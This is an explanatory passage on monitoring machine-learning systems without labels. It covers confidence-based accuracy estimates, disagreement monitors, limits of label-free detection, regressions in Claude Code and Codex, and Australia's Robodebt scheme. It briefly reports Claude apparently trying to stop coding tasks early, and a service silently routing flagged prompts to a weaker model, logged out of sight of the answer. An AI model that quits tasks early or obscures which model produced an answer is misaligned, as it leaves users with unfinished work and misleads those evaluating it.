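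The size of a change in the data need not match the damage, because a small change can affect the cases that the model finds hard. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) reports that several common distance measures did not reliably predict how much accuracy image classifiers would lose. The classifiers were trained with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and natural changes, such as sketches in place of photographs, cut their accuracy by 23 percentage points on average.

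Tests for changed data can also miss a harmful change. Nguyen and colleagues ran five such tests on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that closely imitates an older test set. Models do worse on the newer set, but when given 50 of its photographs at a time, each test raised an alarm in at most 12 percent of trials, barely above the 10 percent false-alarm rate the researchers had allowed.

### Reweighting old cases

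Importance weighting estimates accuracy from labeled old cases and unlabeled current ones. It gives each old case more weight if similar cases have become more common.

For example, a model that predicts which subscribers will cancel might be right for 95 percent of long-standing customers and 80 percent of new ones. Its overall accuracy was 93.5 percent when new customers made up a tenth of the total, but they now make up half. To estimate its current accuracy, the method gives each past record of a new customer a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each past record of a long-standing customer a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, which yields 87.5 percent. The estimate is noisy because a tenth of the past records now determine half of it. The method also can't account for a kind of customer absent from the past records, because there are no records to reweight.

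The method also assumes that people with the same recorded data behave as they did before. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a fault in the data pipeline breaks this assumption, using data from a music streaming service where people who listen less are more likely to cancel. If users actually listen less, more of them will leave, and importance weighting handles the change well. But if the software fails to match users with their listening records and fills in zeros, active users look inactive. Importance weighting then treats them as likely to cancel, even though nothing about them has changed.

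The researchers simulated both changes and compared importance weighting with optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs current records with old ones and makes the opposite assumption, that only the recorded values changed and the outcomes stayed the same. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

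| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the users' activity became zero in the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the change it assumes. When both changes happened together, an operator would have done better keeping the old figure than using either method.

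Leest and colleagues propose recording faults where they arise, such as by logging each failed match or outdated table. The operator can then reproduce the fault and any change in the population on old labelled data and measure the effect. This method generally improved the estimates in experiments with simulated faults, but it cannot help with faults in unlogged parts of the pipeline.

### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

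Many models give a probability with each answer, such as 90 percent for "this is a cat". A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is correct, for example if nine in ten of its answers with 90 percent confidence are correct. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence over the current cases. Neural networks tend to be too confident on unfamiliar data, so this estimate is usually too high.

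Guillory and colleagues proposed using the difference of confidences instead, which takes the drop in average confidence away from the accuracy measured on labelled reference data:

estimated accuracy = reference accuracy − (average reference confidence − average current confidence)

If the model is equally overconfident on both sets of data, the excess cancels out. If it becomes more overconfident on the new data, the estimate is still too high. Using the difference as the input to a regression fitted on artificially distorted images cut the error in predicting accuracy by 46 percent on natural changes.

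Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count the cases with low confidence instead of averaging. Their method, average thresholded confidence, first chooses a threshold *t* on the reference data so that

share of reference cases with *s*(*x*) < *t* = error rate on the reference cases

Here *s*(*x*) is the model's confidence in its answer for case *x*, or a related score that also considers how it spread the remaining probability. The estimate for the current data uses the same threshold:

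estimated error rate = share of current cases with *s*(*x*) < *t*

A batch of ten cases is much too small for real use, but it is enough to work through all three calculations by hand.

| Cases | Confidence in each answer (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, 8 of 10 correct | 99, 98, 97, 96, 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 | 87% |
| Current, no labels | 97, 95, 92, 88, 82, 78, 72, 66, 58, 52 | 78% |

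Average confidence puts the current accuracy at 78 percent. The difference of confidences gives 80 − (87 − 78) = 71 percent. The third method uses a threshold of 75 percent, because two of the ten reference answers were wrong and two reference cases fall below 75. Four of the ten current cases fall below it, so the estimated accuracy is 60 percent. The three methods give quite different estimates from the same twenty confidence scores, and only labels could settle which is closest.

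In tests where labels were available to check the estimates, the thresholded method was usually the most accurate. On natural changes to ImageNet, Garg and colleagues found that its estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 for the difference of confidences and 6.0 for average confidence. They had first calibrated the model on reference data, which improved all three methods. The errors were much larger when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of a familiar category, as when a model trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. On four sets of such images, the thresholded method's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, and the other methods had larger errors.

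Both improved methods start from the reference accuracy, so if that figure is inflated, as the sepsis model's was, the estimate will be too.

### Disagreement between models

If two models give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. An operator can estimate the error rate by training two models on the same data with different random starting points and measuring how often they disagree on current cases. This misses every case where both models give the same wrong answer. On a set of Amazon reviews, Garg and colleagues found that this estimate was off by 17.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for thresholded confidence.

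Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement to raise an alarm and do not try to estimate accuracy. Their method, D3M, appeared in June 2025 and has three steps:

1. The developers train the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case. Random draws from this range serve as alternative models, with no need to train each one separately.
2. They take a batch of cases that were not used in training, draw many sets of alternative answers, and record the largest share of cases on which any one set differs from the model's own answers. Repeating this over many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
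3. In use, the software makes the same calculation for each new batch. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal range.

If the largest disagreement was below 16 percent in nine out of ten calibration batches, a new batch with 22 percent would trigger an alarm. Only the training step needs labels, and the operator does not have to keep the training data after training, which matters for medical records. Setting the threshold at the 90th percentile means that one normal batch in ten triggers a false alarm. With weekly batches, that is about five false alarms a year, compared with one in three years for the invoice chart at its lower threshold.

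The table shows how often D3M detected a real loss of accuracy at this setting. The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Data | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% ± 19 | 25% ± 28 | 69% ± 33 |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 40% ± 10 | 45% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% ± 20 | 93% ± 5 | 99% ± 2 |

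The researchers acknowledge that D3M's results are noisier than those of competing methods. On the heart records, D3M did worse with batches of 20 than with batches of 10, and its results had a spread of 33 points, so one copy of the monitor might catch nearly every failure while another misses most of them. A hospital would run only one copy and would not know which kind it had. On the same records, one of the tests for changed inputs detected 98 percent of failures in batches of 50, but it detected only 4 percent on the photographs.

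D3M did better at ignoring harmless change. In one test, it monitored a model trained on hospital admissions before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. The model's performance hardly changed over later half-year periods, and D3M raised few alarms. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, performed clearly worse when older patients were added to the test data, and D3M detected the loss about as well as the best alternatives.

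The paper also proves guarantees, though for an idealized version of D3M that can search every model with acceptable accuracy on the training data. The guarantees cover yes-or-no predictions and assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Given enough cases, the idealized monitor keeps false alarms near the chosen rate if no acceptable alternative model disagrees with the deployed one more than before.

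That is narrower than a guarantee of few false alarms whenever accuracy holds up, because disagreement can also rise when the alternative model gets worse and the deployed one stays right. According to a lemma in the paper, rising disagreement and falling accuracy are equivalent if disagreement rises by at least 2(*κ* + *ε*), where *ε* is the permitted error and *κ* limits how much the share of cases in any region of the data can change. But the cases on which two models disagree are such a region, so their share can rise by at most *κ*, and the condition as written can never hold. In the other direction, if accuracy falls while the correct answers follow the same rule, at least one acceptable alternative will disagree more with the deployed model.

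### Why no method works in general

A clinic predicts flu for every patient with a cough and for nobody else. In an ordinary month, 270 of its 1,000 patients have a cough, and the clinic later learns who had flu. In a later month, 550 of 1,000 have a cough, and no test results are available. The table gives two possible explanations for the increase.

| Per 1,000 patients | Ordinary month | Flu epidemic | Another clinic sends its coughing patients |
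|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 270 | 550 | 550 |
| Cough and flu | 90 | 450 | 183 |
| Flu without a cough | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| Wrong predictions | 190 | 150 | 373 |

More patients may be coughing because of an epidemic, in which case more people have flu, and nine in ten of them still cough. Or another clinic may be sending its coughing patients, in which case one in three coughing patients still has flu. The error rate is 15 percent under the first explanation and 37 percent under the second.

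A label-free monitor has only the old labelled records and the number of patients who cough, which is 550. These data are the same whether there is an epidemic or the patients came from another clinic, so the monitor must give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in at least one. Importance weighting gives 37 percent, which would be badly wrong in an epidemic, while a method that assumes only the amount of flu has changed gives 15 percent, which would be badly wrong if the patients came from another clinic.

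Garg and colleagues prove that, even with complete knowledge of the old data and all the new inputs, nobody can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model without assumptions that determine how likely each correct answer is for each new input. Anyone who knew those likelihoods could also build the best possible model. If the correct answers for some inputs change while the inputs stay the same, the error rate changes but the data available for monitoring does not, so neither a larger sample nor a better algorithm can help.

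The most dangerous case is when the inputs do not change. A tenant-screening company predicts for landlords whether applicants will pay their rent, but never learns whether they did. Each month it clears 1,000 applicants with an average confidence of 95 percent, and 50 of them later fall behind. Then the government ends a rent subsidy that the company's data never included. The same kinds of people apply, with the same wages and payment histories, but now 200 fall behind.

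None of the methods described above detects the rise in the error rate from 5 to 20 percent, and their estimates don't change. The input tests find no difference, and the importance weights stay close to 1. Average confidence is still 95 percent, the same share of cases falls below the confidence threshold, and the alternative models disagree as often as before.

Information from outside the data can sometimes rule out one of the explanations. The clinic can ask its patients who sent them, and someone at the screening company may read about the subsidy in a newspaper. A monitoring program doesn't have this information unless someone supplies it.

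### How much attention missing labels get

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), covers 94 sources on monitoring practice, including research papers and software vendors' websites. Missing or late labels appeared as a problem in 15 of them, and 8 proposed ways to address it, mostly indirect signs of performance. Difficulty locating a fault (31 sources) and unclear responsibilities or missing skills (30) each came up about twice as often as missing or late labels. The review lists the reliability of the indirect signs as an open problem.

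Drift in inputs and predictions was among the properties that the sources monitored most often, but only two sources monitored concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes like the one in the rent example. Many others tracked predictive performance, which would reveal such a change once labels arrived. For an operator without labels, most available monitoring is therefore poorly suited to detecting this kind of failure.

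Few of the monitoring products come with evidence that they work. Of 78 sources presenting a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only 9 had tested it in a live system. Vendors' websites account for many of the sources without an evaluation, and an untested tool may still be good. But buyers have little evidence to help them choose, and people can mistake the absence of alarms for proof that the model is working.

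### Labelling a small random sample

The direct remedy is to audit a random sample of current cases. Measuring an error rate takes far fewer fresh labels than training a model. Garg and colleagues call collecting such labels prohibitively expensive, which is often true of the number needed for training. If the screening company called the landlords of 100 randomly chosen tenants, it would learn that about 20 had fallen behind on rent instead of the expected 5, far more than chance would explain.

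When accuracy is measured on a random sample of 100 labeled cases, the average error is at most about 4 percentage points, whatever has changed. Thresholded confidence was off by up to 18.3 points on unfamiliar subtypes, but by only 0.8 points where its assumption held. A random sample could need about 2,500 labels to be that accurate. Label-free estimates can therefore save a lot of labeling, but the operator needs some labels to know whether to trust them.

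The time needed to check a sample by hand depends on the task. At five minutes each, checking 50 invoices takes about four hours a week. Reviewing 50 benefit files at two hours each would take 100 hours, so an agency might check ten a week and accept a longer delay in detecting failures. When a system predicts a future outcome, such as next year's rent, reviewers can't label the case until the outcome is known. The sample must also include people the system turned down, because otherwise outcomes may be recorded only for those it accepted.

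Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few labels with many automatic guesses. For monitoring, a second model can guess which decisions are wrong, and the labels show how far off its guesses are:

estimated error rate = guessed error rate in all cases + (true error rate − guessed error rate) in the labelled sample

Suppose the second model marks 6 percent of 10,000 decisions as wrong. In a random sample of 400 of them, it marks 28 (7 percent) as wrong, but human reviewers find 44 (11 percent) wrong. Adding the 4-point difference to the original 6 percent gives an estimated error rate of 10 percent.

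If the second model judges 95 percent of decisions correctly, the margin of error is about 2.2 points. With the 400 labels alone it would be 2.9, and reaching 2.2 without the model's guesses would take about 700 labels. The gain depends on how good the guesses are, and very poor ones can make the margin wider than it would be with labels alone. But the correction removes any consistent bias in the guesses, even after the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases.

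## Small quality losses in language-model services

Companies that sell access to language models rarely learn whether an answer was right, because many requests have no single correct answer and few customers report back. They also change their services often, and any change to the model or the software around it can cause a regression, or loss of quality. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of two episodes in which regressions ran for days or weeks. OpenAI and outside testers have documented similar problems in other services, along with complaints about declines that may never have happened.

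### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first bug to 5 August, when the company's routing software began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users began complaining in early August, but staff found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Two more bugs appeared before anyone found the first.

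| Fault | Began | What it did | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Made answers worse, often for the rest of a conversation | Released on 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own service by 16 September |
| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

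On 29 August, a routine change to how servers shared work sent many more requests to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some customers got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

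Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first complaints, and released the fix for the routing bug 30 days after it began. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the compiler bug, and engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

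### Three product changes in March and April 2026

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a second wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Began | Ended | Did Anthropic expect a loss of quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April | Yes, a slight one |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | No |
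| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | No |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long pauses could make the program look frozen, and it explained the change to users in a dialog box. Its own tests had already shown slightly lower quality at medium effort, so there was little or no detection lag. But the company misjudged how much customers would mind, and it later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

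The second change was meant to save time and money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have deleted old reasoning once, but it kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

The third change was an instruction to the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the model's standing instructions to see what each one did, and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a drop, and they withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

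Anthropic had been looking into complaints since early March, before the reasoning bug existed. Complaints about the bug were later mixed with complaints about the lower effort setting, so it is hard to tell when users first reported the bug. Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive, told LeadDev that publishing the account was constructive but noted that it came roughly seven weeks after the first change.

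### Why finding the faults took so long

Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programming assistant might write a faulty line, run the program, read the error message and correct the line. A test that checks only the finished program would count a success, although the customer waited longer. Anthropic gives Claude's ability to recover as one reason its evaluations missed the 2025 bugs, and says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised more sensitive ones, but in 2026 its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users described.

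Privacy rules also slowed the 2025 investigation. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, and this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

In 2026, some Anthropic employees used a test version of Claude Code instead of the public one. An internal experiment made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic called sessions left idle for over an hour a corner case, but they were normal for the programmer Simon Willison. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

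In 2025, overlapping bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints were contradictory and did not point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers because it looked routine.

### How small losses hide in test scores

OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025, but a small loss of accuracy is much harder to notice in individual answers. Suppose a service completes 70 percent of coding tasks, and a bug halves that rate for the requests it affects. The table uses the earlier formula for comparing two success rates, with the same 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

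| Loss | New success rate | Independent tasks needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| The bug affects 0.8% of requests | 69.7% | 421,000 |
| All requests get slightly worse | 67% | 3,760 |
| The bug affects 16% of requests | 64.4% | 1,100 |

At its original rate, a bug like the routing error would be almost impossible to detect in an overall score. Engineers would have a better chance of finding it by comparing results from each type of server separately.

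Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because only tasks on which the results differ help to show which version is better. If only the old version succeeds on 5 percent of tasks and only the new version on 2 percent, the gap is still 3 points, but the number needed is about

7.84 × (0.05 + 0.02) / 0.03² = 610

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a paired comparison of this kind, called McNemar's test, to detect small losses. This method saves fewer tasks when a model's answers vary at random. If the results differed on 30 percent of tasks, detecting the same gap would take about 2,600 tasks. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this variation.

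Anthropic reported that the instruction to write shorter messages caused "a 3% drop" on one evaluation, but did not say whether this meant three percentage points or 3 percent of the previous score. If the previous score was 70 percent, the new score would be 67 percent in the first case and 67.9 percent in the second. Distinguishing 67.9 percent from 70 percent would take about 7,600 independent tasks per version. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its size, but two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

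MarginLab, an independent group, began testing Claude Code every day because of the 2025 episode, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. It runs 50 programming tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change must be about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant with 50 results, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400. A 3-point loss would therefore usually go unnoticed in a week of tests but might show up after a month. A CUSUM chart could combine the daily results more efficiently, but the instruction to write shorter messages was in place only long enough to produce about 200 task results.

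### An audit of 6,852 session files

Users also examined their own records. The most widely shared analysis covered 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April 2026. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account behind it to Stella Laurenzo, the chip maker's senior director of AI. According to a copy posted by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Claude itself wrote the report from one engineer's logs.

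Until 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made. Between 8 and 23 March, it read 2.0 files per edit. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6 to 34 percent between those periods. The engineer interrupted it 0.9 times per thousand actions in the first period, 5.9 times in the second, and 11.4 times from 24 March.

| Claim in the audit | Anthropic's response |
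|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less in March | Partly confirmed: the company had lowered the default effort on 4 March |
| Sessions got even worse in late March | Consistent with the reasoning bug, which began on 26 March |
| The decline began in mid-February | Not confirmed, and none of the three changes had begun |
| The decline followed a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users | Disputed: the company said that it had hidden the reasoning without reducing it |
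| The amount of reasoning depended on how busy the service was | Denied: the company said that it does not degrade its models to meet demand |

Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, so most of the decline came before the first change Anthropic acknowledged. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, offered one possible explanation, which was that a feature introduced in early February let the model decide how much to reason (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). The audit's baseline also began before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so part of the difference may come from the switch to a new model.

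The engineer's own work changed too. In early March he went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. A script he wrote to catch Claude trying to stop early went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. That is weak evidence of a change, because he wrote the script in response to the behaviour, and the earlier zero may mean only that he was not yet counting. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the reported symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, although the company's account does not verify every claim.

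Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47 percent drop in Claude's code quality (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). His team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks. Without the methods behind both this figure and Anthropic's 3 percent, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from measuring different things.

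### Similar problems at other companies

OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming tool, Codex, after releasing a new model on 15 September 2025. Usage figures had shown no immediate sign of trouble. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* on 31 October that the team had found several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Replacing a long conversation with a summary reduced accuracy, especially when it happened repeatedly, and this was happening in more sessions over time. A bug also made answers switch languages partway through in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

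OpenAI moved all its employees to the public version months before Anthropic promised to do the same for more of its staff. It also improved the command for reporting problems, so engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. These reports avoid part of the privacy problem because users choose which conversations to submit.

The investigation still missed a regression that had shipped on 1 October. Fitch, an outside user, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* how a security measure changed the settings passed to other programs that Codex started. The fault produced no obvious error messages and appeared only in release versions on certain setups. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, and OpenAI had a fix the next day. Detecting the fault therefore accounted for almost all of the delay. Fitch's account does not establish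 how many people the fault affected.

Customers often cannot tell when a provider changes a service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to a possible next word, which should stay nearly the same if nothing has changed. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 providers, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. Two of the providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details. Some of the changes may have been improvements or harmless updates.

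Some services do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead looks for prompts whose answers shift noticeably after even a tiny change to the model, and sends them repeatedly. This costs one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only a model's answers.

Anthropic later made a deliberate change that could also mislead testers. When its safety filters flagged a prompt for Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026, the company's apps sent the prompt to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. A tester who didn't check the logs could have blamed Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's mistakes.

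### Perceived declines

Users can also report a regression where there is none. In April 2026, the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent on its test of made-up answers. The first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30 (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*). On the six tasks common to both tests, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft found that the score fell from 87.6 to 85.4 percent, mostly because of one made-up answer. Claude Code did have problems at the time, so a bad test and a real decline can coincide.

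People may also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For the same pairs of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose over time. The study tested whether harder prompts or changes to the website could explain the increase, and repeated the analysis with dated versions of models, which are less likely to have changed. It attributes the trend to rising standards. However, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider can alter the configuration behind a name and still regard it as the same model, so even dated versions may change.

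Quality can also fall for a particular user even when the model has not changed. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy dropped within the first 20 turns of a long conversation. The replies stayed coherent and became more alike, so monitors that watched for incoherence missed the failure. A user whose conversations gradually get longer could easily mistake this for a regression in the model. The questions people ask also change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that a fixed model fell further behind models trained on newer prompts as the months passed.

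A customer can rule out most of these explanations by saving a set of tasks with checkable answers and running them regularly in new conversations. Because the tasks and the marking stay the same, a drop too large to be chance points to a change in the service. These tests also help people who run Claude Code unattended. One user quoted by InfoQ warned that a loss of quality is obvious to someone working with the tool directly, but may not show up in an automated process until three tasks later.

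## Complaints treated as user error

A complaint that reaches an operator on the day of the first harm does not shorten the detection lag if the person who reads it assumes the customer made a mistake. That assumption is easy to make when many complaints are unfounded, as Anthropic's staff found with their first routing bug. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission, and the public complained about it for the last three of those years. Government lawyers had described the fault before the scheme began.

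### How income averaging created debts

Robodebt's central rule was simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had people's reports of their fortnightly earnings, while the tax office had totals from their employers. The software compared the two and prompted the person to explain any difference. If the person did not reply, or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It recorded a debt for any fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit received. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later described this process in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

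Suppose a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100 (the real rules are more complicated). A casual worker has no shifts in the first half of the year and claims the benefit. In the second half she finds work paying $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
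| Benefit received | $500 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | None claimed |
| Supposed overpayment | $450 | $0 |

She earned $26,000 over the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the bill to $6,435.

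The errors from averaging income do not cancel out. People claim benefits when they are earning less than usual, so averaging overstates their income in those fortnights and creates a false debt. It understates their income in better fortnights, but they receive little or no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt. Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay. Before Robodebt, officials used it occasionally, usually when the recipient agreed that her income had been regular.

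Human Services had compared its records with tax data before, but its officers used to examine about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and ask employers for details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to disprove the figures. Some of the earnings were about five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months.

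### Warnings before the first debt

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services' own analysis that year found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage does not show how large the differences were, but it gave Human Services good reason to stop and measure them.

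In January 2015, a Social Services official strongly advised against the proposal. Human Services then removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from a draft briefing. The version that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed on 20 February still mentioned a need for new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The government expected the package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

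A pilot in May and June 2015 covered 2,600 people, and about 60 percent of them did not respond when the department tried to contact them, so the automated system would probably use averaging on most people. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but according to a November email it was "not progressing to the Secretary". By then the scheme had been running manually since 1 July, with staff raising the debts.

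### Complaints from staff, claimants and tribunals

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, noticed that the new process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then more senior managers. The online system went live that July with about 1,000 people and expanded in September.

By December 2016, many people with demonstrably wrong debts had told their stories in newspapers and on social media. Some had first heard of their debts from debt collectors. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organizations, wrote to the minister and named averaging as a cause. Human Services insisted that the letters had no error rate and released figures showing that about 80 percent of those sent between July and December had ended in a debt. Critics called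 the other 20 percent an error rate. Both sides were counting averaged debts as real ones. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging, so the true error rate could have been far higher than 20 percent.

In early 2017, Campbell assured staff that the method of assessing income had not changed. Taylor emailed her directly to correct this, writing, "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers." The former minister Bill Shorten quotes this line in *Don’t feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme*. The Attorney-General's Department dates the email to 25 January, but the Northern Daily Leader dates it to February. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

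The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had meanwhile opened an inquiry. Social Services first gave his office a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or court decision. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman criticized many practical problems but concluded that the system's debts were accurate based on the available information. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

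Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn government decisions. Several tribunal members cancelled debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. If Human Services disagreed, it should have referred the decisions to Social Services, which could appeal to a higher level of the tribunal. Instead, it corrected the individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, later claimants could not learn that the same argument had already won.

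One such decision reached Social Services in mid-2018 and prompted it to consult a law firm. The firm's draft advice in August rejected averaging based on tax data, but nobody had it finalized or acted on it. Two recipients then took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first case, government lawyers warned in March 2019 that averaging had no legal basis, and Human Services tried to end the case by recalculating the recipient's debt to zero. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion about averaging. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

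### Dating the recognition

The government had evidence of Robodebt's fault before it raised the first debt, so the fault was detectable throughout the scheme's life. The government failed to act on that evidence for all 52 months from July 2015 to November 2019. How much of that period counts as detection lag depends on who had to recognise the fault for it to count as detected.

| Who understood, and when | Detection lag | Delay after recognition |
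|---|---|---|
| Officials who knew of the legal advice, before the launch | None | 52 months |
| Ministers and department heads, by the start of 2017 | 18 months | 34 months |
| The government formally, after the Solicitor-General's advice | 50 months | 2 months |

The Royal Commission's findings fit the first two rows best. The Commission concluded that officials who prepared the proposal knew about the legal problem, and that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent to others by the start of 2017. The last row shows how an organization can appear to have acted promptly by treating all but the final warning as inconclusive.

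### Findings and compensation

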